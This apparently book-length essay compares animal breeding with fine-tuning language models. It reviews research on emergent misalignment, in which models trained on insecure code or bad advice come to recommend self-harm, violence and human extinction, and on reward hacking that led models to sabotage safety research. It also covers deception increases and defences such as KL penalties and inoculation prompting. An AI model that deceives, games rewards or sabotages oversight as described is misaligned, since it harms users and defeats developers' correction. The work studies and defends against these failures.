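The derivation treats DNA sequences as points in a smooth space. It assumes that traits change almost linearly near the average genotype and that offspring resemble their parents on average. It does not establish which learning algorithm evolution most resembles. According to Vanchurin, that depends on how random fluctuations in evolutionary change vary together, which nobody has measured directly.

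### How learning one example changes another

Developers don't usually train on a behaviour as such. They train on examples, and each example changes the model's answers to others. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, worked out this effect for language models. Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, develops the theory from simpler cases. The change in the model's log-probabilities on one example, after a step of training on another, is approximately

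−η × normalisation × kernel × prediction gap

The prediction gap is the difference between the model's probabilities and the right answer. If the model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.2, the gap for that answer is 0.2 − 1 = −0.8. The gap sets the strength and direction of the update, much as β does in breeding. The kernel determines how much the update affects the other example, and the normalisation term keeps the probabilities adding up to one.

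Ren illustrates this with a network that learns to recognise handwritten digits. One step of training on a "4" made the network more likely to call an image of a 9 a "4", because the two digits have similar gradients. It had almost no effect on an image of a 0. With more training, such effects built up between several pairs of digits, then faded as the network approached its final state. One likely reason is that the training set also contained correctly labelled 9s, so in breeding terms selection was acting on the side trait too.

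The kernel K is symmetric, like G, so a push on A would change B as much as an equal push on B would change A. The effects between digits weren't quite symmetric, which Ren attributes to the other two terms. So a side effect that runs only one way isn't enough to show that the kernel is wrong.

Ren and Sutherland use the theory to suggest why fine-tuning can strengthen some false answers. They hypothesize that learning a response to one question may also make the model more likely to use phrases or facts from that response when answering another.

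Ren and Sutherland also describe a "squeezing effect", which can occur when training pushes an answer's probability down. Suppose a model gives three possible answers probabilities of 70%, 25% and 5%, and has a separate adjustable score for each. One large gradient step against the third answer, with a learning rate of 1, changes the probabilities to about 81%, 18% and 1%. The second answer becomes less likely, though training did not target it, because the step raises the most likely answer's score more than the second answer's. Direct preference optimization trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. If developers run it for too long, even the preferred answers can become less likely, and they think the squeezing effect explains this.

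Part of this effect is unavoidable, like some of the starch loss in the Illinois maize, because probabilities must sum to one. But that constraint doesn't determine which of the remaining answers become more likely.

### Why the equation only holds for small steps

The formulas assume that each score changes linearly with the model's parameters near their current values. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), which applies the same equation to models that refuse harmless requests, includes an error term that grows with the square of the learning rate. Halving the learning rate therefore roughly halves the predicted change and quarters the error.

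Suppose that A is 3x and B is 2x + 2y − 4x², where x and y are the two parameters and both start at zero. The gradients at that starting point are (3, 0) and (2, 2), as before. With a learning rate of 0.1, one step of training on A moves x to 0.3. The predicted rise in B from the equation is 0.6, but B rises by only 0.24. With a learning rate of 0.01, the predicted rise is 0.06 and the actual rise is 0.056.

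Ten of the smaller steps also bring x to 0.3, where B has again risen by only 0.24. Multiplying the first step's prediction by ten still gives 0.6, while recalculating the gradients before every step gives 0.276, which is much closer. Small steps make each prediction accurate, but a forecast over many steps also requires an up-to-date kernel. Once x passes 0.25, further training on A lowers B, so the side effect reverses, much as it did in the two-gene example when selection changed the frequencies.

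How fast the kernel changes depends on the model and the training. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) notes that the kernel stays nearly constant in sufficiently wide networks that are properly initialised and trained with small learning rates. It may also change little during fine-tuning that moves the parameters only slightly. Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2025), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, show that a penalty for moving away from the pretrained parameters makes fine-tuning equivalent to learning with the neural tangent kernel. That result applies to training that keeps the model close to its starting point, which may not suit a developer who wants a large change.

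Ren relies on a weaker assumption. In the digit experiment, the size of the kernel changed a great deal, but the order of the effects stayed fairly stable. The digits most affected by training on a "4" were largely the same throughout. G has often behaved similarly, as it did in the salt-adapted worms.

Evidence from language models is mixed. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) tested whether the first step of fine-tuning could predict later changes in a 14-billion-parameter model. Nadaf measured how strongly the model favoured harmful answers over acceptable ones on questions unrelated to the training data, then calculated how much the first step should shift that preference for each group of questions. The predictions correlated at 0.77 to 0.80 with the actual shifts, even after 375 steps.

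This result is less impressive than it sounds. The relation between forecast and shift was already about as steep at step 20, so most of the movement the forecast predicts probably happened early and then stayed. The forecast mainly identified questions on which the model's preferences were easy to move, whatever the training data. It didn't identify which data would do harm, since an ordinary conversation pointed towards the harmful answers slightly more than insecure code did.

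Nadaf also examined three published models that did become broadly harmful after training on bad advice. Adjusted for step length, their total parameter changes pointed towards the harmful answers only one-fifth to one-seventh as strongly as a single first step on insecure code. So the direction that raises harmful answers fastest at the start poorly describes where training eventually took those models.

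Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, found a larger change in the kernel itself. They compared the gradients of insecure and secure code examples with those of harmful answers unrelated to code. Before fine-tuning, a randomly chosen insecure example matched the harmful answers more closely than a secure one 43% of the time in a Mistral model, slightly less than the 50% expected by chance. Fine-tuning on insecure code raised this to 87%. In a Qwen model, it rose only from 55% to 60%.

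For Mistral, then, calculating these gradients before training would have given no warning, even though the link was strong afterwards. This doesn't directly contradict Nadaf's result, which came from a different model and a different comparison. But it is a good reason not to assume that the kernel at the start of fine-tuning will still describe the model's behaviour as training continues.

### Where breeding and training differ

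G describes differences among individuals, while K describes how one model's behaviour depends on its parameters. This difference mostly favours the trainer, because training doesn't require existing variants and so can't run out of them the way Pug breeders have for muzzle length. As long as no chosen behaviour's gradient is an exact linear combination of the others, the trainer can produce any desired set of small changes in those behaviours with some small step.

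A model with billions of parameters may have a great deal of room to change one behaviour without changing another. Nadaf found cosines of only about 0.02 between a first training step and the gradient of the preference for harmful answers. If two behaviours' gradients met at that angle, holding one behaviour still would reduce the gain in the other by only 0.04%. Holding 2,500 such side behaviours still, with gradients at right angles to one another, would eliminate the gain. This suggests only that avoiding one side effect over a single step should reduce the gain very little. It doesn't mean that side effects are negligible, because a cosine of 0.02 is still thousands of times larger than the one Nadaf found for a random direction.

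Breeders have to wait for useful combinations of genes to appear, then infer G from noisy measurements of relatives. A training program calculates the gradient directly, and much faster than a breeder could get comparable information about a herd. Reddy and colleagues processed 939,343 training examples in about an hour on eight specialised chips. They used a compressed version of each gradient, from only the model's last four blocks.

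The advantage applies only to behaviours that the trainer can turn into a smooth score. A judgement that an answer is harmful has no gradient, so Nadaf used the probabilities of pre-written answers instead. On that measure, training on insecure code moved the model slightly further towards harm than training on the same code presented as teaching material. When the models wrote their own answers, the order was, if anything, reversed: the judge rated 1.8–5.2% as misaligned after training on the insecure code and 4.5–8.0% after the teaching version. A trainer can therefore have the exact gradient of a substitute measure and still be misled, as the pig breeder who wanted muscle was misled by live weight.

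A trainer's largest practical advantage over a breeder is probably the choice of data. A breeder who wants a flat-faced dog that breathes easily must find or produce such dogs before selecting them. A trainer can write examples that show the wanted combination of traits, or remove examples that train the model away from it.

Reddy and colleagues took a large public fine-tuning dataset, discarded the 20% of examples whose gradients best matched those of unsafe answers, and trained several small models on the rest. In one of them, an attack designed to obtain harmful answers succeeded 37% of the time, down from 47.7% with the full dataset. When another language model chose which 20% to discard by reading the examples, the rate was 47.3%. The gradients apparently contained useful information that was hard to see in the text. More filtering isn't always better, since discarding 40% by gradient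 removed the benefit in a second model.

The freedom to choose data also makes side effects harder to interpret. A set of good medical answers may be polite, confident and long as well as correct, and training reinforces all of these properties directly. A rise in confidence might be a correlated response to training for accuracy, or a direct result of the confident wording in the examples. Biologists separate direct effects from correlated ones by measuring the traits and estimating β. To do the same, a trainer would need examples that vary in confidence independently of accuracy.

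Genetic correlations reflect ancestry, development and past selection. The links between behaviours in a language model come largely from pretraining. Behaviours that tend to occur together in text may end up sharing parameters, though this still has to be tested for any particular link. Nadaf found a link between different kinds of bad advice before any harmful fine-tuning, but the model had already been through post-training, so we can't tell from this result whether pretraining created the link.

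This difference doesn't consistently favor breeders or developers. Developers can change the pretraining data, whereas breeders can't change their animals' ancestry, but pretraining a large model again is expensive. As with replicate lines from the same few foxes, a side effect that appears every time developers fine-tune one base model may still be peculiar to that model. In Reddy and colleagues' experiment, the fine-tuned Mistral model's gradients also linked insecure code to harmful answers written by Qwen, with a score of 83%. Qwen's gradients linked insecure code to Mistral's answers only 25% of the time, well below chance.

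A model's parameters stay where they are when training stops, so a new combination of traits is easier to keep than it was with the fly wings. Unwanted changes also persist, unlike the infertility in Mather and Harrison's flies, which went away. The developer has to notice the damage and either train again or go back to a saved copy.

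## Narrow training that changes a language model broadly

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's language model GPT-4o on 6,000 ordinary requests for Python code, each answered with code that had security flaws. Afterwards the model also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. It told users to electrocute themselves, recommended violence to people short of money and argued for wiping out humanity. Researchers use the term emergent misalignment for broadly harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples.

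In a breeder's terms, insecure code was the target trait and the answers to everything else were side traits. Betley's team also trained control copies of the model. According to Reddy and colleagues, copies trained on secure code did not become broadly harmful, and neither did copies trained on insecure code with a harmless educational purpose. The secure-code control shows that training on code isn't enough to cause the effect. The educational control suggests that the apparent purpose of the code matters, although Nadaf's results, if anything, suggest the opposite.

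Researchers usually measure emergent misalignment with open-ended questions from the original study, such as what the model would do if it ruled the world. Many use only eight of them. Another language model gives each answer two scores from 0 to 100, one for alignment with human values and one for coherence. An answer typically counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence, which excludes gibberish.

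### Bad advice in many models

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, extended the experiment to advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. For each field, they generated 6,000 questions with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. Training GPT-4o on any set of wrong answers made it broadly misaligned, while training it on correct answers did not. Bad advice in every field had a stronger effect than insecure code. When good and bad examples were mixed, mild misalignment appeared with 25% bad examples for health advice and 75% for code.

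Wang and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning causes emergent misalignment simply by erasing a model's safety training. They repeated the experiment on a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests. Training on bad advice made it about as misaligned as the ordinary version, so forgetting how to refuse can't be the whole explanation. They also produced emergent misalignment with reinforcement learning, by rewarding a model for wrong answers. A reward contains much less information than a written answer, so they took this as a sign that training can easily produce broad misalignment, perhaps because the model already represents something like it.

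Other models vary widely in how strongly they respond to narrow training. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight openly available models on each of 13 datasets, then tested them for eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and abuse. They left out test items on the same subject as the training data. They measured each change as a share of the room left for things to get worse, so a behaviour that rises from 20% of answers to 60% scores 0.5. The average score ranged from 0.565 in Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 in Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear relation to model size. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained control models on the same questions with good answers, and these models hardly changed.

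Both extreme results need some caution. Ministral lost almost seven percentage points on tests of general ability, so some of its bad answers may be plain mistakes. Qwen3.8-27B's apparent immunity may come from the training method, LoRA, which leaves a model's original parameters unchanged and trains small additions to them. In this model, the additions reached the attention mechanism in only 16 of 64 layers. Each combination of model and dataset also had only one training run.

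Training on insecure code, the original example, produced essentially no misaligned answers to the usual eight questions in these models, but it did increase discriminatory answers in the larger test.

Emergent misalignment meets the three criteria for a correlated response much better than the foxes' floppy ears did. It recurs in many models, exceeds the change in matched controls, and increases with how well the model learns the narrow task. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) trained one model on risky financial advice with many learning-rate schedules. The better a run had learned the advice, the less aligned its answers to other questions were (a correlation of 0.84 between training loss and alignment on 320 questions). They looked for runs that had learned the advice equally well but stayed better aligned, and on the largest question sets they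 found none that was ahead by more than about 4 points out of 100.

Zhang and colleagues also trained models on human answers to chemistry questions from an online forum, using either the most downvoted or the most upvoted answer to each question. The downvoted answers caused more misalignment, but the upvoted ones caused some too, so some of the harm may come from fine-tuning itself.

### Training for warmth

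Training for a harmless trait can also have broad side effects. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, trained five models to sound friendlier. They had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot responses from real conversations to sound warmer without changing the facts. After fine-tuning on these rewrites, the models made more mistakes on factual and medical questions and were more likely to support conspiracy theories.

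| Test | Rise in error rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Medical knowledge | 8.6 |
| Common falsehoods | 8.4 |
| Conspiracy theories and disinformation | 5.4 |
| Trivia | 4.9 |

After adjustment for differences between models and tests, warmth training raised the error rate by 7.4 percentage points. (The paper's abstract gives a higher range, 10 to 30 points.) The increase was 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad, and 11 points when the user stated a wrong belief with the question.

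Several checks support the idea that warmth caused the errors. The warm models wrote shorter answers, but adjusting for length reduced the effect only from 7.4 to 7.0 points. Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style. These cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points above the originals' to 13 points below, so fine-tuning on these conversations does not by itself make a model inaccurate.

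The cold models resemble a line that breeders select in the opposite direction. If warmth and error were linked the same way in both directions, cold training should have made the models more accurate. One model improved slightly, but the accuracy of the other two changed little. Perhaps the original models were already fairly neutral in tone, so cold training had less to change.

It is also unclear how much of the change was a side effect. Ibrahim and colleagues defined warm language to include validating the user, and a model that learns to validate people may well agree with their mistakes. Some of the extra errors on questions in which users stated a wrong belief may therefore have been part of the trait being trained. This explanation works less well for plain trivia questions, which contained no opinion to validate. Some of the rewritten training answers might also have softened a correction,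 although the researchers compared 50 of them with the originals.

A developer who ran only the usual tests would have missed most of these side effects. Warm models did about as well as the originals in mathematics and general knowledge, except that the smallest model lost 8.6 points in general knowledge. They also refused harmful requests about as often. Warmth training therefore changed some untargeted traits but left others about the same.

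### Persona features

To find out why training on bad car advice can lead a model to recommend robbing a bank, Wang and colleagues examined the model's activations, the lists of numbers that each layer computes as it processes text. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations down into a few components from a large collection, here 2.1 million. Each component, or feature, corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, and people can often interpret it by reading the texts in which it is most active.

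The researchers compared GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning on bad data and chose the 1,000 features whose activity had increased most. They then tested these features by adding them to the activations or subtracting them. Ten had especially strong effects. Adding them made the ordinary GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting them made the misaligned versions behave better.

The strongest of the ten features, which Wang and colleagues call the "toxic persona" feature, is most active in quotations from morally dubious characters. Several of the others are linked to sarcasm, including sarcastic bad advice. Wang and colleagues' explanation is that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many kinds of speaker. Strengthening a feature for malicious speakers lowers the training loss by making bad advice about cars more likely, but it also changes what the model writes about other subjects. Similarly,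 when a gene affects several traits in an animal, selecting for one of them can change the others.

This is better evidence than a correlation between the features' activity and harm, because the researchers changed the features directly. The toxic persona feature also separated all the misaligned models in their main comparison from the aligned ones. It became noticeably more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, even though the usual questions still detected no harm at that level.

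Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, looked for shared mechanisms at a lower level. They fine-tuned three copies of a 3-billion-parameter model, one each on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless sports advice. They then ranked 368 attention heads, components that carry information between positions in a text, by how far each pushed the model's activations towards those typical of misaligned answers. Three heads were in the top five for all three copies. Random rankings would produce about 0.001 such heads on average (368 × (5/368)³). But some overlap was likely anyway, because all the top heads were in the six layers just below the one where the researchers measured the effect.

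The stronger test was to replace the output of each copy's top five heads with the output of the same heads in the original model.

| Training data | Misaligned answers | After reverting top five heads | After reverting random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports advice | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

These few heads clearly matter, and transplanting the three shared ones from one copy to another partly preserved their effect. But more than half of the harm remained in the medical copy. The test used only nine questions, and all three datasets consisted of advice. Training on such similar datasets may change similar parts of a model even if no single mechanism explains all emergent misalignment.

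Wang and colleagues' own results also suggest that no single feature accounts for the broad change. Adding the toxic persona feature made GPT-4o recommend more illegal acts but did not make it less accurate, while adding one of the sarcasm features caused factual errors. Models trained on insecure code were more likely to mention a desire for control or to violate privacy, and those trained on bad advice were more likely to give users harmful recommendations. None of the fine-tuned models matched the pattern of behavior produced by any one feature.

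### Distance from the training data

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that when a model is fine-tuned on bad data, the harm spreads more to prompts that resemble the training prompts. They collected 822 real user prompts that could plausibly receive a harmful answer. Before fine-tuning, they measured how far the model's activations for each prompt were from the average for the training prompts. They then fine-tuned the model and scored how harmful its answers were. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, prompts further from the training data tended to receive less harmful answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73. For the original models, the correlation was only −0.07.

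The figure of −0.73 describes groups of prompts. Li and colleagues sorted the prompts by distance, put them into groups of up to 20 and compared the group averages, which removes much of the variation between individual prompts. If the relation is roughly a straight line, a correlation of size r between individual prompts becomes

r / √(r² + (1 − r²)/20)

between groups of 20. A correlation of 0.73 between groups then corresponds to only about 0.23 between individual prompts, which would explain about 5% of the variation in harm. Some of the remaining variation is measurement error, since the automatic scores had a correlation of only 0.60 with a human's. So distance is a real influence on where the harm appears, but a weak guide to any particular answer.

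Zhang and colleagues predicted the harm scores of individual questions more accurately. They generated at least 50 answers to each question to reduce noise, then fitted a statistical model to predict the average score from the language model's activations before fine-tuning. The statistical model explained between 20% and 50% of the variation on questions not used to fit it. But fitting it required harm scores from other questions, which Li and colleagues' distance does not need. Its predictions may also partly reflect which questions tend to get harmful answers whatever the training data, as Nadaf's forecast did. The fine-tuned models' scores had a correlation of about 0.3 with those of the base model, which had no safety training.

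Zhang and colleagues also measured how fine-tuning changed the activations. The more a test question overlapped with the training prompts before fine-tuning, the more similarly its activations changed. In a middle layer, this overlap accounted for about 73–84% of the differences between questions, while overlap with random directions accounted for less than 5%. In the last layer, overlap with the training prompts accounted for less than 30%.

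Evidence from a different kind of training also supports the similarity account. In *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment in LLMs*, Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026) trained two 7-billion-parameter models to stop refusing requests in one area, such as cybersecurity. The models also refused less often in some other areas, especially those that their early layers represented similarly to the trained area.

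Li and colleagues then changed the format of the training data while keeping the content. For example, they turned bad medical advice into short computer functions that returned the same advice, and insecure code into a conversation about how to write it. Training data in the code format produced 52.5% less misalignment, on average, than the same content as conversation. If a single switch responded only to the harmfulness of the content, the format would make no difference. The similarity account predicts the result, because the usual test questions are conversational and so more closely resemble the conversational training data.

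The format also affected the models' internal activations. For each fine-tuned model, Li and colleagues calculated a misalignment direction, the difference between its average activations for misaligned and aligned answers. Earlier work had found nearly the same direction across different datasets, and Li and colleagues found this too for datasets in a conversational format. In one model, the directions for bad medical and financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, but those for bad medical advice and insecure code had a cosine similarity of −0.04. In another model, even the same medical advice in the two formats gave directions with a cosine similarity of only 0.46.

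A model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.5% of the time. When the researchers removed its own misalignment direction from its activations, the rate fell to 1.3%. When they removed the insecure-code model's direction instead, the rate rose to 15.3%. This is one test of one model with a low initial rate, but a developer who assumed that the same misalignment direction works for every model, and removed the insecure-code one, would have made this model worse.

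Li and colleagues reject the persona explanation. When they instructed the original models to act evil, they found no consistent relation between distance and harm. The correlation ranged from −0.66 to 0.69 across four models, whereas after fine-tuning on insecure code it ranged from −0.64 to −0.86. This shows that fine-tuning differs from an instruction to act evil. It doesn't rule out persona features, because the instruction applies equally to every question, while fine-tuning could strengthen a feature more in some contexts than in others.

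Distance from the training data is also an incomplete explanation. Adding one or a few random tokens to the end of a question hardly changes its meaning, but in four fine-tuned models, the average harm score of the answers varied by 52 to 74 points on a 100-point scale depending on which tokens were added. Distance predicted almost none of this variation. A direction that Li and colleagues fitted to the harm scores of other prompts predicted it better, with correlations of 0.53 to 0.75.

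### Quick recovery and the length of answers

Emergent misalignment can seem as easy to reverse as turning off a switch. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and trained it on secure code. After 120 examples, only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. Training it instead on 120 examples of good health advice, a different subject, reduced the rate to 0.5%.

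In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice about the same questions, then on the risky advice again. The first round made the model misaligned, but it recovered within about 40 safe examples. The second round of risky advice did not make it misaligned again, which at first suggested that the safe training had given it lasting protection.

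Rao and colleagues then noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. They rewrote the safe answers to be about as long as the risky ones and repeated the experiment. This time, the risky advice made the recovered model misaligned again, so the apparent protection had come largely from the length of the answers. Their summary says that the rapid recovery also largely disappeared, but the detailed results support this less clearly, because they still describe the model as recovering quickly when the answers were of similar length.

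As often happens in breeding experiments, two things changed together, and the researchers initially credited the one they had in mind. This makes a quick recovery weaker evidence for a switch, at least until someone repeats the GPT-4o experiment with answers of equal length. GPT-4o's recovery may have had a different cause, since Rao and colleagues studied one smaller model and mainly one kind of advice. The risky advice did cause broad harm, so their result doesn't show that emergent misalignment is an illusion.

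Rao and colleagues also looked for a sudden change inside the model. Earlier researchers had reported that the trained parameters turn sharply in a new direction as misalignment begins. Rao and colleagues found one such turn during the first round of risky training, but it didn't coincide with the rise in harmful answers or recur in later rounds.

Both recovered GPT-4o models had nearly stopped giving harmful answers to general questions, but the one trained on good health advice was more likely to keep writing insecure code than the one trained on secure code. The narrow behaviour and the broad one are therefore at least partly separable.

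### One switch or graded similarity

The persona and distance accounts are easier to reconcile than their authors sometimes suggest. In its last step, a language model multiplies a list of activations, h, by a table of parameters to get a score for each possible next token. If training changes only this table, one step on a prompt with activations h₁ changes the scores for another prompt, with activations h₂, by

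(h₁ · h₂) × push

Here the dot product plays the part of the kernel, and the push combines the learning rate with the prediction gap.

In an invented example, each prompt has three activations. The first is high in any conversation, the second in medical questions and the third in requests for code. A developer trains a model to give bad medical advice on prompts with activations (2, 2, 0), and each unit of push makes harmful answers more likely.

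| Prompt | Activations | Change, in units of push |
|---|---|---|
| The training prompt | (2, 2, 0) | 8 |
| A question about diet | (2, 1, 0) | 6 |
| "I'm bored" | (2, 0, 0) | 4 |
| A request for code | (0, 0, 2) | 0 |

All conversational prompts share the first activation, so each moves by at least 4. Removing that activation would stop the harm from spreading to "I'm bored", so a researcher might reasonably call it a switch. But the harm also fades as prompts become less like the training data. If rewriting the advice as code changed its activations to (1, 2, 2), the effect on "I'm bored" would fall from 4 to 2, much like the halving that Li and colleagues observed. Real fine-tuning changes many layers, so the example shows only that a shared component and graded similarity can both affect how harm spreads.

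Across the 104 fine-tuned models of Domingues and colleagues, the misalignment rate on the usual eight questions accounted for about 60% of the variation in eight separate behaviours. That looks like a common factor, similar to overall body size in birds. However, part of this association must come from comparing different models, since some change more than others on every measure. The other 40% is too large to ignore. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates on the eight questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 in at least one behaviour.

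The evidence favours a shared component whose strength depends on the prompt. A pure switch can't easily explain the effect of format or the different patterns of harm, and similarity alone doesn't explain why changing a few features or heads removes so much of the harm. The shared component may not be the same for every kind of training data, since the directions for conversation and code were nearly unrelated. Most tests for a shared component have used bad advice, where one would most expect to find it.

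For a developer, the 40% matters most for behaviours that the usual questions reveal least, such as deception. The misalignment rate accounted for 79% of the variation in hostility to humans but only 28% of the variation in deception. Deception also increased more than any other behaviour in nine of the 13 datasets, even though it was already common in the original models and so had limited room to increase. Training on one set of wrong mathematical answers produced no misaligned answers to the eight questions but shifted deception by 0.31, so someone who checked only the overall rate would have concluded that this training had done no harm.

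## Attempts to separate linked behaviours in training

Training a model on bad medical advice usually makes it harmful on other subjects, but this may be avoidable. Biologists tested a similar link between butterfly eyespots by selecting against it. Anna Soligo and colleagues (2026) tried the nearest equivalent with a language model, training it to give bad medical advice while penalising changes in its behaviour elsewhere.

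### Penalising change elsewhere

The penalty compares the probabilities that the original model and the new one give to each possible answer. If the original model gives an answer probability q and the new model gives it probability p, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is

D = Σ p ln(p/q)

added up over all the answers. Suppose the original model answers a question about diet safely 90% of the time and harmfully 10% of the time. If training changes those figures to 85% and 15%, the divergence is 0.012. If it changes them to 50% and 50%, the divergence is 0.51. The training program then minimises

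loss on the medical examples + λ × divergence

where λ is the weight of the penalty. This works like stabilising selection, in which animals near the current average do best. There is no pull on the side traits while they stay where they are, and the pull gets stronger the further they move.

Soligo and colleagues found a narrow solution. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, report that narrow and broad misalignment have separate linear representations (roughly, different directions in the model's activations) and that fine-tuning produces the broad one by default. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, report that the narrow solution requires a larger change to the parameters and is less stable.

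The earlier two-parameter example shows why a narrow solution might need a larger change. A step of (0.3, 0) raised behaviour A by 0.9 but also raised B. Raising A by 0.9 while holding B fixed takes a step of (0.3, −0.3), which is about 41% longer. In general, holding B fixed multiplies the step length by 1/√(1 − r²), where r is the cosine between the two gradients. A training program that follows the steepest direction for A will therefore tend to change B too.

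According to Kaczér and colleagues, after Soligo's team removed the penalty, a small amount of further training was enough for the misalignment to spread. Bolstad's fly wings also went back to normal, but only after all selection had stopped. Soligo's team did something more like continuing to select for the target trait while no longer selecting to keep the side traits constant, so breeders would expect the side traits to change again.

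Training can separate bad medical advice from general harm, though this has a downside. The link between them therefore looks more like the one between the lengths of the wild radish's flower parts than the one between the colours of two eyespots. The penalty can protect only the behaviours that come up in the comparison questions, which a developer has to choose in advance.

### What the separation costs

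Kaczér and colleagues looked at the same problem from the position of a company that lets customers fine-tune its models. The company wants to stop broad harm without stopping customers from teaching a model something unusual. The researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on four sets of bad examples (code, legal, medical and security advice) and tried several safeguards. For medical advice, the most informative results were these:

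| Safeguard during training | Misaligned answers to general questions | Misaligned answers to medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.8% | 51.7% |
| KL penalty | 1.6% | 35.8% |
| Persona vector | 0.2% | 29.7% |
| Inoculation prompt | 9.8% | 52.5% |
| Selected good examples | 1.5% | 52.4% |

The KL penalty removed more than 90% of the general harm but also almost a third of the target behaviour, partly because the researchers calculated the divergence on the fine-tuning examples themselves. The penalty therefore opposed the bad medical advice directly as well as the harm elsewhere. It also stopped the model from learning an arithmetic task in which the usual symbols had swapped meanings. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 30–38% accuracy on the three altered versions of the task, and fine-tuning with the penalty reached 0–1%. The penalty did not lower accuracy on a more realistic task, answering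 questions in Faroese, where the model scored 44.6% with it and 41.6% without.

A persona vector is the average difference between a model's activations when it follows an instruction to be evil and when it follows one to be helpful. The researchers added this vector to the activations during training and removed it afterwards. They reasoned that the parameters wouldn't need to learn the evil trait if the vector already supplied it. The method almost eliminated the general harm. But when they used reinforcement learning to teach a smaller model mathematics, accuracy rose from 66% to 91% without the vector, stayed at 66% with a weak one and fell to 38% with a strong one.

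The selected good examples did best overall. Kaczér and colleagues scored each candidate from a general set of harmless answers by

(loss in misaligned models − loss in an aligned model) / loss in the aligned model

with a small constant in the denominator to avoid extreme values. An answer with a loss of 1.5 in the misaligned models and 1.0 in the aligned one scores about 0.5. High-scoring answers are those that a misaligned model would be unlikely to write, so training on them selects against the side trait directly. Adding only 5% of such examples brought the general harm down by 94% on average across the four datasets, with no loss of the narrow behaviour. Many of the top-scoring answers were refusals, which made the model's general answers less coherent, so the researchers filtered those out.

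Each figure in the table comes from a single run. The measured side traits were coherence, three harmless tasks and the usual eight questions, each in three formats. The results on deception showed that those questions can miss a lot. The questions are also nothing like the medical training data.

### Asking for the unwanted behaviour

In inoculation prompting, developers add an instruction to the training examples that requests or permits the unwanted behaviour, then leave the instruction out when they use the model.

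Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) tested inoculation prompting on reward hacking, which means getting a high reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. They gave models factual information about reward hacks, then trained them by reinforcement learning in programming environments where those hacks worked. The models learned to cheat, and at about the same time they began to misbehave in other ways, including trying to sabotage safety research. According to Dubiński and colleagues, inoculation prompting reduced this wider misalignment by 75–90%, and Anthropic has started using it to train Claude.

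MacDiarmid's team suggest that instructions permitting a model to cheat work by breaking an association from pretraining. In ordinary text, a character who cheats is often untrustworthy in other ways, but cheating with permission doesn't imply a bad character.

The size of the training update may also matter, at least in fine-tuning on written examples. Suppose a model gives a bad answer a probability of 0.05 without the instruction and 0.60 with it. The prediction gap is then −0.95 without the instruction and −0.40 with it, so the instruction makes the update less than half as strong. Anything the model does learn comes from prompts that contain the instruction, so it might behave badly again on similar prompts.

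Dubiński and colleagues found that a behaviour suppressed by inoculation often returns when a prompt resembles the instruction used in training. In one experiment, they fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 90 questions whose answers matched Adolf Hitler's biography, mixed with 3,000 ordinary examples. Without inoculation, the model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time when a question used the same unusual format as the 90 examples. The researchers then trained ten models with the added instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Seven of them gave the name 1% of the time or less when tested without the instruction. When the researchers put the instruction back, the nine models they analysed gave the name nearly every time (they excluded one in which inoculation had failed). The opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", also brought the behaviour back in many cases.

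The results varied a lot between runs. A different inoculation prompt worked better, and the behaviour then returned only under very similar instructions. Still, a developer who tested these models without any instruction would have thought the problem was solved.

Anthropic's use of the method differs in ways that probably help. In reinforcement learning, a model trains on its own answers, and MacDiarmid's models also wrote out their reasoning. Dubiński and colleagues tested both factors by training models to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions. When given the exact training instruction, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers to the general questions 11.6% of the time after training on its own answers and 21.6% after training on another model's. Similar and opposite instructions had no effect after training on its own answers. For another model, DeepSeek-V3.1, the rate was 18.4% without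 reasoning in the training data and 3.1% with it. The reasoning accounts for only part of that drop, because deleting it from the same data raised the rate only to 6.3%. None of these experiments used full reinforcement learning.

### When the separation depends on the prompt

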